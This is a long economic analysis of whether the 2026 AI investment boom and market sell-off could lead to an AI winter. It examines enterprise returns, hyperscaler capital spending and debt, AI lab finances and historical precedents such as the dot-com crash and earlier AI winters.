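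The way firms plan to pay for AI also creates a risk. In Gartner's finance survey, 54% of respondents planned to fund their larger AI budgets for 2027 partly by cutting administrative and sales costs, including staff. Many of them expect AI to make those cuts possible. If the savings don't arrive, finance chiefs will have to find the money elsewhere or reduce AI spending in 2028, well before 2030. Some may cut staff before the AI is ready and lose the people who knew how to make it work.

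Customers may also be paying less than AI costs to provide. If the $5 running cost in the invented cases were really $15, with investors covering the difference, charging the full cost would raise the totals to $55 and $105. The first firm would keep using AI, but the second would go back to paying people. So current sales don't show how many customers would remain if AI companies charged enough to make a profit.

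### The delay before a new technology pays

Firms often gain little from a general-purpose technology, one useful across most of the economy, until they reorganize around it. The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example in 1990. Around 1900, many factories replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came mostly in the 1920s, about forty years after electric light and power became available. By then, factories had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

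While a firm reorganizes its work around AI, its accounts can look worse than if it had bought none. For example, a company might pay $1 million a year for AI and spend another $3 million in the first year redesigning its work and retraining staff.

| Year | Cost | Benefit | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $0.5 million | −$3.5 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $2 million | −$2.5 million |
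| 3 | $1 million | $3 million | −$0.5 million |
| 4 | $1 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

This company would be among those with no return in a survey taken in either of the first two years. A finance chief who demanded payback within twelve months would cancel the project. Gartner analyst Nauman Abbasi, quoted in IT-Online, warns that such demands are a real risk.

There is some evidence that AI is at this stage. In Gartner's survey of chief executives, 63% named a radical redesign of their operations as one of the best ways to speed up returns. But only 4% of the CIOs in IT-Online's report had explicit plans to redesign jobs for people and AI agents working together. If the gains come from redesign, most companies haven't started the work that would produce them.

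This explanation can be used to excuse any failure. In 1988 a seller of expert systems could have told disappointed customers that they had not reorganized enough, and some of them would never have got their money back. AI is also easier to adopt than electricity was, because an office worker can start using it without rebuilding anything. That should shorten the delay, so defenders of AI can't reasonably ask for a forty-year wait.

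### Disillusionment or slow adoption

The evidence so far shows that buyers are adopting AI slowly and are disappointed with the cost savings. It does not yet show the disillusionment that leads to a winter, because buyers who had lost faith would be cutting their budgets. The evidence from programming fits this reading. AI used to slow expert programmers down and now probably speeds them up, but the extra code can overload the people who review it.

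The main evidence on the other side is that the success rate Gartner reports for AI projects is still one in five, even though organizations have found many more uses for AI. If firms were learning, the rate should eventually rise, though it could stay level for a while because companies keep starting new projects, which lower the average while older ones mature.

Surveys could settle this by grouping companies by when they started using AI. If adoption is merely slow, companies that deployed AI in 2024 should report clearly better returns in 2027 than those that deployed it in 2026, and they should be expanding its use. If AI doesn't pay, the early adopters will have no better returns than later ones, and they will be the first to let their contracts lapse.

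It would also help to know what companies do with the money after an AI project fails. A company that cancels a chatbot and spends the same budget on a coding agent is still learning where AI pays, but one that returns the money to its general budget has begun to withdraw from AI. Price increases would provide a quicker test. If AI companies raise prices and most business customers renew anyway, AI is probably worth more to those customers than it costs, whatever they say in surveys about whether it has transformed their business.

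## Whether the spending can be financed

Data centers have to be financed years before customers' monthly payments for AI come in. A crash mostly hurts companies that need new money, so the forecast's third claim, that investors and customers withdraw, depends partly on who is financing the boom.

### What the hyperscalers spend

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. At the end of October 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a combined $750 billion or so that year, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for 2027.

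| Year | Combined capex | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $240 billion | |
| 2025 | About $400 billion | 67% |
| 2026, planned | About $750 billion | 88% |
| 2027, one bank's estimate | Up to $1,163 billion | 55% |

The last row may cover more companies than the others, which would exaggerate the growth.

Capex now uses up nearly all the cash these businesses produce. Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion over the twelve months to March 2026, but its *free cash flow*, the cash left after capex, was only $1.2 billion, according to an analysis on Euronext. In the third quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow was $9.1 billion and Microsoft's was $18.6 billion, down 27% from a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

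The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026 found that free cash flow had turned negative that year at most American hyperscalers, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). Kommersant's *ЕЦБ предупредил об угрозе долгового пузыря на рынке искусственного интеллекта* (2026) adds that the ECB expects this to last until 2028. Kommersant calls this a loss but almost certainly means negative cash flow, because the companies are very profitable. Seven large technology companies, including the four above, earned $141.6 billion in the third quarter, 21% more than a year earlier. Profits can rise while cash flow is negative because a company pays for its chips upfront but spreads the expense over several years in its accounts.

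Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027 to exceed their operating cash flow by about $163 billion. That is a lot to borrow in a year, but it is only 14% of the spending, and the companies would still pay for the other $1 trillion themselves. They could borrow less by paying less to shareholders. In 2025, The Economist's *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar tech boom* reported that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had split $800 billion of operating cash since 2023 about equally between capital spending and shareholders. The amount they could redirect from shareholders has probably shrunk since then, but lenders alone can't force these companies to stop building.

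### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before it could sell shares to the public contains the best figures for any leading AI laboratory. The table takes its 2025 figures from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* and its 2026 figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). An auditor must check the annual figures in an American prospectus, but usually not the half-year ones.

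| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Operating loss | Over $8 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Net loss | $42 billion | $80.7 billion |

Most of Anthropic's net loss is an accounting effect. Investors hold notes that they can exchange for Anthropic shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic. It made up $72.4 billion of the loss for the half-year and required no cash.

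The compute bill matters more. Anthropic spent about $1.59 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but $0.55 in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI company loses more money as use grows, though they include only one profitable quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spending $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure in the coming years, more than the $375 billion that Zitron counted.

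OpenAI publishes less, and reports of its run rate conflict. In late September, Axios put it near $70 billion. About ten days later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), the higher number came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, and OpenAI normally doesn't.

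OpenAI's actual sales fit a run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. Its revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives about $10 billion for the third. A run rate of $70 billion implies about $5.8 billion in September, which would leave only $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than two average months of the previous quarter. A run rate of $50 billion implies $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August. This check is rough because OpenAI's measure combines active subscriptions with a projection from recent use.

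Growth then seems to have stopped. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Two flat months after a surge may not mean much, but OpenAI has promised to pay for about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times the November run rate. The company says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Even if all of that is cash, it would cover only about eight months of those payments.

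### Repaying one year of data centers

Suppose companies spend $750 billion on data centers in one year: $450 billion on chips and other computing equipment, and $300 billion on buildings and power supplies that last 20 years. The money costs them 7% a year. After paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, they have 60 cents of each dollar of revenue left to repay the investment. All these numbers are assumptions.

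To repay a sum *P* in equal yearly payments over *n* years at interest rate *r*, a company pays

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

each year. If the chips last six years, the equipment costs about $94 billion a year and the buildings $28 billion, or $123 billion before rounding the parts. At a 60% margin, the companies need 123 / 0.6 = $205 billion in revenue each year. If the chips last only three years, the equipment costs $171 billion a year, and the revenue needed rises to $333 billion.

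| Assumptions | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% interest, 60% margin | $333 billion | $205 billion |
| 10% interest, 60% margin | $360 billion | $231 billion |
| 7% interest, 40% margin | $499 billion | $307 billion |

Halving the life of the chips would hurt the finances far more than adding three percentage points to the interest rate. A price war that cut the margin to 40% would hurt them nearly as much as the shorter chip life.

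OpenAI's run rate and Anthropic's July figure of $65 billion add up to $115 billion, well below $205 billion, but the hyperscalers also sell computing to thousands of other companies. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had sales of $33.2 billion in the third quarter, up 48%, and Google Cloud's sales slightly more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Together, their annualized sales were about $105 billion higher than a year earlier.

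That growth has to pay mostly for data centers from 2025, when the four companies spent about $400 billion. By the same formula, that spending requires about $109 billion in yearly revenue if the chips last six years and $178 billion if they last three. Two of the four companies' cloud businesses had already added almost enough revenue to reach the lower figure. But some of the growth is unrelated to AI, and some comes from laboratories that pay their cloud bills with investors' money.

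The revenue required also accumulates as each year's investment is added to earlier ones still being repaid. If companies spent $750 billion every year for six years, they would need about $1.2 trillion in revenue in the sixth year if chips last six years, and $1.1 trillion if they last three. The totals are similar because the spending is the same, but with three-year chips companies would have only half as many in use, so each chip would have to earn nearly twice as much.

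### How debt entered

Hyperscalers first borrowed openly. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds with good credit ratings, and Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027. Agencies often rate these companies AA− or higher. The ECB warned in August that such ratings may rely on assumptions about future revenue that turn out to be wrong.

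Investors seem to have had similar doubts. According to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the extra interest they demand from hyperscalers has risen relative to other companies with the same rating, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB also pointed out that the debts last longer than many of the chips. If a company sells a ten-year bond to buy chips that are useful for four years, it still has six years of payments to make after that.

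Other borrowing doesn't appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the usual arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A group of investors sets up a separate company to own a data center. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, and the new company borrows from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler then signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity, and the new company uses these payments to service its debt. The hyperscaler may also guarantee some of the debt. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has an obligation much like a loan but reports most of it as a future operating expense.

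Estimates of these obligations have grown quickly, partly because they cover different companies and types of obligation. In February 2026, Moody's counted $662 billion in leases that had not yet begun at the five largest American hyperscalers, according to Fortune (2026). In November, the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in such leases at seven companies, plus more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the service. The ECB's total for eight companies was $4.5 trillion, up 287% from its 2025 figure, as Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* reports.

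The $4.5 trillion is a total of commitments, not outstanding loans, and much of it is for computing that companies have not yet received and expect to resell. The total probably also counts some of the same money twice. Anthropic, one of the eight companies, buys compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also among the eight. If Google needs to buy chips to serve Anthropic, the total can include both companies' commitments, although Anthropic's payments are supposed to cover Google's purchase. The danger is that Google would still owe the chipmaker if Anthropic couldn't pay.

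Neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, have less room for error. On 25 November, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%, according to CNA (2026). New lenders would probably demand close to that rate, though CoreWeave doesn't pay it on bonds it has already sold. Repaying $10 billion over five years costs $2.4 billion a year at 7% and $3.2 billion at 18%. CoreWeave can't simply add the difference to its prices, because it competes with hyperscalers that can borrow far more cheaply.

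### Nvidia as a lender

Nvidia has sold chips to companies that it also finances, by buying their shares or guaranteeing their debts. In the simplest case, Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports $10 billion in revenue, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. This is a good investment if the laboratory later finds enough customers, but otherwise Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer.

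Guarantees can be more important than investments because they let others borrow. Christopher Brown of Synovus Securities told Reuters that Nvidia's support "is what makes much of this debt finance-able" (Banerjee, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's exit jolts tech world, raises AI concerns*). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had clashed with Jensen Huang over the risks, according to a Reuters article in Interaksyon. Nvidia cut a proposal to support an OpenAI data center project in Ohio from $250 billion to $120 billion, and now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such deals.

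Circular financing makes demand look stronger than it is, but probably not by enough to explain the whole boom. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve counted more than $100 billion in stakes that hyperscalers and chipmakers hold in AI laboratories and young cloud companies. Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. Most of that money must have come from other sources, mainly hyperscalers with profitable businesses. A sudden end to Nvidia's support would hurt OpenAI and the young cloud companies much more than Amazon.

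### Who would bear the losses

The ECB compared the rapid shift to debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles, though it did not call AI a bubble. It worried that a change in investors' mood could spread losses from shares to bonds. It said that AI companies' valuations depended on "ambitious earnings expectations" and that expensive financing or cheaper rival models could disappoint investors. It conceded that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations so far.

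By June 2026, European banks had promised only €24.3 billion in financing to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The ECB considered the banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks but was more concerned about investment funds and other lenders with weaker safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). If such lenders took heavy losses, neoclouds and the separate companies that own data centers would find it harder to borrow.

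Shareholders have also taken on some of the risk. ECB staff expected companies to raise about $212 billion by listing on American exchanges in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Companies don't have to repay money raised by selling shares, so a failed project loses money for shareholders without bankrupting the company. But share sales depend heavily on investors' confidence, and several companies postponed their listings that autumn.

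### Power, memory and local opposition

Companies may be unable to spend all the money they can raise, because they may not get enough power for new data centers in time. At Huang's figure of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, $750 billion would pay for about 7.5 to 9.4 gigawatts of data centers if all of it went to AI. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 would pay for 11.6 to 14.5 gigawatts. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Storm found that gas turbines ordered now may not arrive until 2030.

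Memory chips are also scarce. In April 2026 Samsung expected the shortage of AI memory to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Meta raised its spending plan that month partly because components had become more expensive, as Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports. So part of the growth in capital spending buys no extra compute. If equipment and construction prices rose by 20%, $750 billion would buy what $625 billion bought before.

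Opposition to data centers has grown as well. Croucher cites research finding that they raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. In the November 2026 midterm elections, many local ballots included measures to restrict data centers. Democratic gains also led investors to expect more regulation and a slower, costlier expansion.

These limits make capex harder to interpret. If it grows by 20% in 2027 instead of 55%, a shortage of transformers could be the reason as easily as a loss of confidence. Falling rents for AI chips would suggest weak demand, while rising rents would suggest a shortage.

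### The sell-off of October to December 2026

An index of chipmakers' shares peaked in June. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October, and a few days later investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than they had thought.

Companies' results in late October made matters worse. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value on 29 October after a senior executive acknowledged that searches in its AI Mode bring in less advertising revenue. Amazon's online store sales grew by only 2%. Meta said it would bet even more aggressively on AI, and its shares fell by 10%. Microsoft's shares ended that Thursday slightly down despite strong cloud sales and restrained spending.

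Democrats then did well in the midterm elections on 3 November. On 12 November Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, and its shares dropped by 14% that day before recovering to close 4.3% lower.

The worst week began on 16 November. Nvidia reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year, but its shares fell 23% over the week. Anthropic listed on 19 November in the largest public offering ever, which raised $81 billion according to the Wall Street Journal, or $91 billion according to the news agency AFP. The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, wiping out its gains for the year, according to Daily Sabah. The index fell 10% over the week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020.

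Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday, 23 November, and the shares jumped. But on 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, briefly stood 20% below its October record. Chip shares were more than 43% below their June peak, and Anthropic traded as low as $73.85, 11% below its offering price. The cost of insuring against default reached records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, which showed that investors' worry had spread from shares to debt.

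A partial recovery followed. By 3 December Anthropic's shares were 45% above the offering price and about 63% above their low eight days earlier. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% to close at about 24,187, after investors learned that OpenAI was missing its revenue target and that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly report late. Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*.

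### Doubts about AI and other causes

Some of this fall would have happened to any expensive shares. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. Higher rates hurt companies that expect most of their profits far in the future. If an investor requires a yearly return of 9% instead of 8%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $42 today instead of $46, a loss of 9%. Profits due next year lose only about 1%. New tariff proposals and rising inflation also unsettled investors on 25 November.

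The scandal at Nvidia mattered to AI companies mainly because investors feared that a new chief executive would lend less to customers. It was not evidence about whether AI is useful. The election is harder to classify, because a change in control of Congress doesn't affect what a model can do, but laws that slow construction would raise the cost of running it.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 3.8% on 4 December, while most shares in other industries held up better. Interest rates can't explain the fall. Weak employment figures that day led traders to expect fewer rate increases in 2027, and government bond yields fell, both of which should have helped technology shares. OpenAI's missed target is a natural explanation, though the news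 about Nvidia's filing came at the same time.

Alphabet's fall in October was also mostly about returns, since it followed directly from the company's results. Chip shares had been falling for months before the election or Huang's resignation. In The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, attributes the whole sell-off to fears that AI was bringing in less money than people had hoped. That was probably the largest single cause, but Nvidia's terrible November and government bonds paying 5% also contributed.

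Business results were much better than share prices suggested. Dell raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time in 2026, and its shares fell by 5.7% the next day. The number of organizations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 within a year, Hindustan Times reports. Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence because it shows only that companies were still buying chips, while investors were asking whether those companies would earn their money back. The fall in Anthropic's compute costs relative to its revenue and the growth of the cloud businesses address that question more directly.

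### What cut would mark the start of a winter

None of the four largest spenders had cut its 2026 plan when it reported results in October. Amazon repeated its figure of about $220 billion, and Alphabet kept its limit of $205 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected, but maintained its guidance. These results came before the worst of the sell-off. The companies normally update their plans when they report results, so their next reports, in late January 2027, will be the first good evidence of how they have reacted.

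Financing has already become slightly tighter. Nvidia reduced its commitment in Ohio, and OpenAI cut its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. But investors are still willing to value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, so they have not given up on AI.

A cut of 10% or 20% in the hyperscalers' capex would be terrible for Nvidia and might bankrupt several neoclouds, but it would leave spending far above its level in 2025. Even a 50% cut, Grunewald's threshold, would reduce capex from $750 billion to $375 billion, only slightly less than the four companies spent in 2025, when people were already worrying about a bubble. If capex first rose to $1,163 billion in 2027, halving it would leave $582 billion, more than they spent in any year before 2026.

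A better sign of a winter would be if the hyperscalers' combined capital spending fell by more than half from its peak, dropped below its 2025 level, and stayed there for at least two years. Funding for AI laboratories and start-ups would also have to fall, since the hyperscalers could stop building because they had enough data centers. The first warning would be several hyperscalers planning to spend less than the year before even though chips and power were available.

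A fall in capex could also be a false alarm. A hyperscaler that leases a data center instead of building one reports lower capex for the same computing capacity, so anyone watching for a winter should add new lease commitments to capex. Spending can also stay high after a winter has begun, because a company that loses confidence in AI in 2028 may still have to pay for buildings and chips it ordered in 2026. New orders would fall first, and total spending might not fall until a year or two later.

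## Whether a market crash would become a winter

Nvidia's shares lost about 60% of their value in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites that fall in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) to show that such drops are common. He used option prices to estimate about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. AI research continued through the 2022 crash, but companies now pay for much more of it with borrowed money and share sales, so the next crash could do more damage.

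### From share prices to research

A crash first makes it more expensive for companies to raise money. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that companies issued over $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, including $279 billion by hyperscalers. In three months, the extra interest investors demanded to cover the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 points for Oracle. CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Refinancing all of it at the higher rate would add about $2.6 billion a year in interest. But CoreWeave's loans don't all fall due at once, and Amazon and Microsoft can pay for most of their data centers without borrowing.

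Developers cancel data centers when they can't borrow. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that ran into delays, withdrawals or bans in 2026. It also cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that only about 35% of the planned projects were credible. Cancelling the other 65% would remove very little compute that would otherwise have been built.

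A withdrawal by customers would be more serious. Some contracts let them leave if a data center opens late. Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says “SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders”* (2026) cites a November Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was discussing changes to its capacity plans for 2027. Other contracts are much stricter. Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure* reports that Meta must pay more than $450 billion for leased capacity whether it uses it or not. If a customer does leave, another may take the space. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, found that companies renting out chips still had customers lined up for years, even as analysts lowered their spending forecasts.

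Some suppliers will probably fail. Gartner predicts that 80% of neoclouds will close or be absorbed by 2030. Their chips will still work, and a new owner will rent them out at any price that covers electricity and staff. The failure of a large customer would be worse. Oracle borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could bear the loss much more easily than Oracle, because the $10 billion it received from OpenAI in the September quarter was only 11% of its revenue.

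AI companies can also save money by training smaller models. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 post by the activist Remmelt, pointed out that companies can cut training and research at short notice, while data centers for inference need years of use to pay for themselves. According to Világgazdaság, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, 27% of it for paid use. The other $6.5 billion went mostly on training, research and free users. Cutting that by a fifth would have saved $1.3 billion and turned Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of $0.6 billion.

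So an AI company can survive a crash by doing less research, which makes research cuts the most dangerous step for the field. Another commenter described a possible cycle in which models improve slowly, investors leave, laboratories cut costs, and models then improve even more slowly. Cheaper compute could break this cycle. If a laboratory's budget and the price of compute both halve, the laboratory can still train a model as large as before. But a laboratory that signed a long contract at a fixed price won't benefit unless its supplier agrees to renegotiate.

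Finally, researchers may lose their jobs. One commenter thought that companies wanting an AI team would buy failed AI companies, and that Microsoft might take over OpenAI. Remmelt replied that the failure of one leading company would probably bring down others, because investors would lose confidence in the whole industry. Even then, profitable companies such as Google could hire many of the researchers, though those who left for other fields would be harder to win back.

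### The crash of 2000 to 2002

By late November 2026 the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% from its October peak, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg summarizes. In 2000 the index lost almost 15% between its peak and the end of the year. The worst of that crash came after 2000. The Nasdaq lost about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

Investment fell nearly as far. American venture capital investment dropped from roughly $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, and telecom companies cut their capital spending by about half. Many of them went bankrupt, including WorldCom and Global Crossing. They had laid fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. At the rate they assumed, traffic would have grown about 160-fold in two years instead of fourfold.

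Most of the fiber was still unused in 2002, and new owners bought it cheaply. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt. Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up and the networks were used, but many of the companies that built them did not survive.

Internet use kept growing throughout the crash. The number of users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to more than 600 million in 2002. Amazon's shares fell more than 90% from their peak, but its sales grew from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002.

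This precedent is less reassuring than it seems. Funding fell by much more than half and stayed low for years, so the internet would have met the financial part of the test for a winter. The number of new computer science majors at departments surveyed by the Computing Research Association also fell, from about 16,000 in autumn 2000 to about 8,000 in 2007.

AI chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than fiber. The table assumes that each asset loses value evenly over its life.

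| Asset | Assumed life | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber | 25 years | 80% |
| Data-center buildings and power supplies | 20 years | 75% |
| AI chips, if they last longer | 6 years | 17% |
| AI chips, if they soon become obsolete | 3 years | 0% |

In the earlier example, 60% of a $750 billion investment goes to computing equipment. After five years, 30% to 40% of the investment's value would remain, about half as much as with fiber. Researchers could use cheap compute for a few years after a crash, but somebody would then have to buy new chips.

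Because chips have short lives, a glut of them would also end sooner than a glut of fiber. A telecom company with spare fiber could go many years without laying more, but an AI company that still had customers in 2031 would have to replace most of the chips it bought in 2026.

Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, sees another difference. He argued in March that the computing capacity companies are building is in use, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). He is right, but customers do not pay for all of that use. Paid use accounted for barely a quarter of Anthropic's spending on compute, and investors can stop funding some of the rest.

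### A verdict on how companies finance AI

Croucher argued on 23 November that the sell-off reflected investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, and that the technology could thrive even if many of its financiers failed. Cahn (2026) agreed a week later in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*. He thinks investors have realized that capital spending is unsustainable, but he also thinks AI itself has never been stronger. His examples include AI that designs chips and circuit boards or does PhD-level battery research. He invests in young AI companies, so he sees such progress early but also has an interest in believing in it.

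Cahn also gives the best reply to this view. When money became scarce in 2022, software start-ups survived by cutting staff. A company with $10 million in revenue and a gross margin of 80% had $8 million left after serving its customers, and it could cut staff until it broke even. Most AI start-ups have few employees and spend nearly all their money on chips. If one with the same revenue spends $7 million serving customers, it has only $3 million left, and cutting staff saves little. It must then raise money at a lower valuation or go bankrupt. Cahn doubts that venture funds will rescue these companies, because many of the funds spent their whole budgets in 2026.

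He is probably right that many start-ups will fail, and NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) predicts the same for 2027. But the biggest research budgets belong to large companies, and lower chip rents would reduce the main expense of start-ups that pay market prices. Sequoia, Cahn's firm, once argued that cheaper computing would mostly hurt investors and help founders.

OpenAI's flat revenue is a better objection to Croucher because it involves customers, not just lenders. But NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* points out that one company's missed target does not show that demand for AI has collapsed.

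### The earlier winters and the present

| | 1970s | Late 1980s and early 1990s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Governments | Companies, DARPA and other governments | Hyperscalers, lenders, shareholders and customers |
| Concentration of funders | ARPA in the US, one research council in Britain | DARPA dominated American research, but many companies bought products | Four companies planned about $750 billion in capex |
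| What the product earned | Almost nothing | Large savings at DEC, little at many other firms | $16.3 billion in half a year at Anthropic, but little profit |
| Upkeep | People corrected machine translations | About half of XCON's rules changed each year | People check AI's work and connect it to other systems |
| Cheaper substitutes | Human translators | General-purpose workstations and databases | Older, smaller and Chinese AI models |
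| What survived, or would survive | Several British groups and most of DARPA's AI program | Working expert systems and research under other names | Trained models, buildings, power supplies and, for a few years, chips |

Whether a crash would become a winter depends most on how concentrated AI funding is. A few executives could halve AI investment in 2028 almost as easily as a few officials cut research in the 1970s. Hyperscalers compete, so one might keep spending when another stops. But they sell computing to some of the same AI laboratories and have many of the same shareholders, so they could all lose confidence at the same time.

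Pontus Wärnestål, an AI researcher at Halmstad University, said in Realtid's *“Blaskig vinter” nästa anhalt för AI* that companies tend to cut projects once they start asking for results, as they did after the boom in expert systems. Today's models don't need an engineer to rewrite thousands of rules, as expert systems did, but a firm that has to check every answer may also decide that the upkeep isn't worthwhile.

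Wärnestål also compares providers of language models to the makers of Lisp machines, who disappeared when the market settled on a few platforms. This similarity is more superficial, because customers who left Lisp machines for workstations were still using AI, as are those who leave OpenAI for a Chinese model. By contrast, when the American government chose human translators over machines, it withdrew its money from the field.

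*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) notes that during the second AI winter many research groups returned to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Today's boom depends on that method, so the best ideas can survive a decade of lost funding.

Wärnestål himself expects at most a mild, "slushy" winter. He thinks AI is now too embedded in other systems to collapse completely, though the term "AI" may lose some of its appeal.

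### Other routes to a winter

A disaster could turn people against AI even if it were profitable. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, said in February 2026 that commercial pressure to release poorly tested products had made a "Hindenburg moment" very plausible, according to The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in 1937, killing 36 people and destroying public confidence in passenger airships. The article's examples of such a disaster include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a hack carried out with AI.

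flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* replies that AI disasters already happen constantly without causing a backlash. That is too dismissive, because one spectacular accident can affect people more than many small ones. But AI is a much more varied technology than the airship, and a car crash is a weak reason to stop using a coding assistant. Nuclear power may be a closer precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, some countries gave up building new plants, but most existing plants kept running.

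Laws could also restrict AI. American bans and pauses on data centers rose from about 20 in December 2025 to over 500 by October 2026, according to Citi figures cited in Kollmann's *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*. UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity expected to open in 2028. Even if companies lost all of that, they would still add the other 70%. Scarcity would also make existing data centers more valuable. Partly for this reason, Amazon's and Microsoft's shares each rose 6% the day after the midterm elections, though they fell the next day. A law against training larger models would harm investment much more than local limits on construction would.

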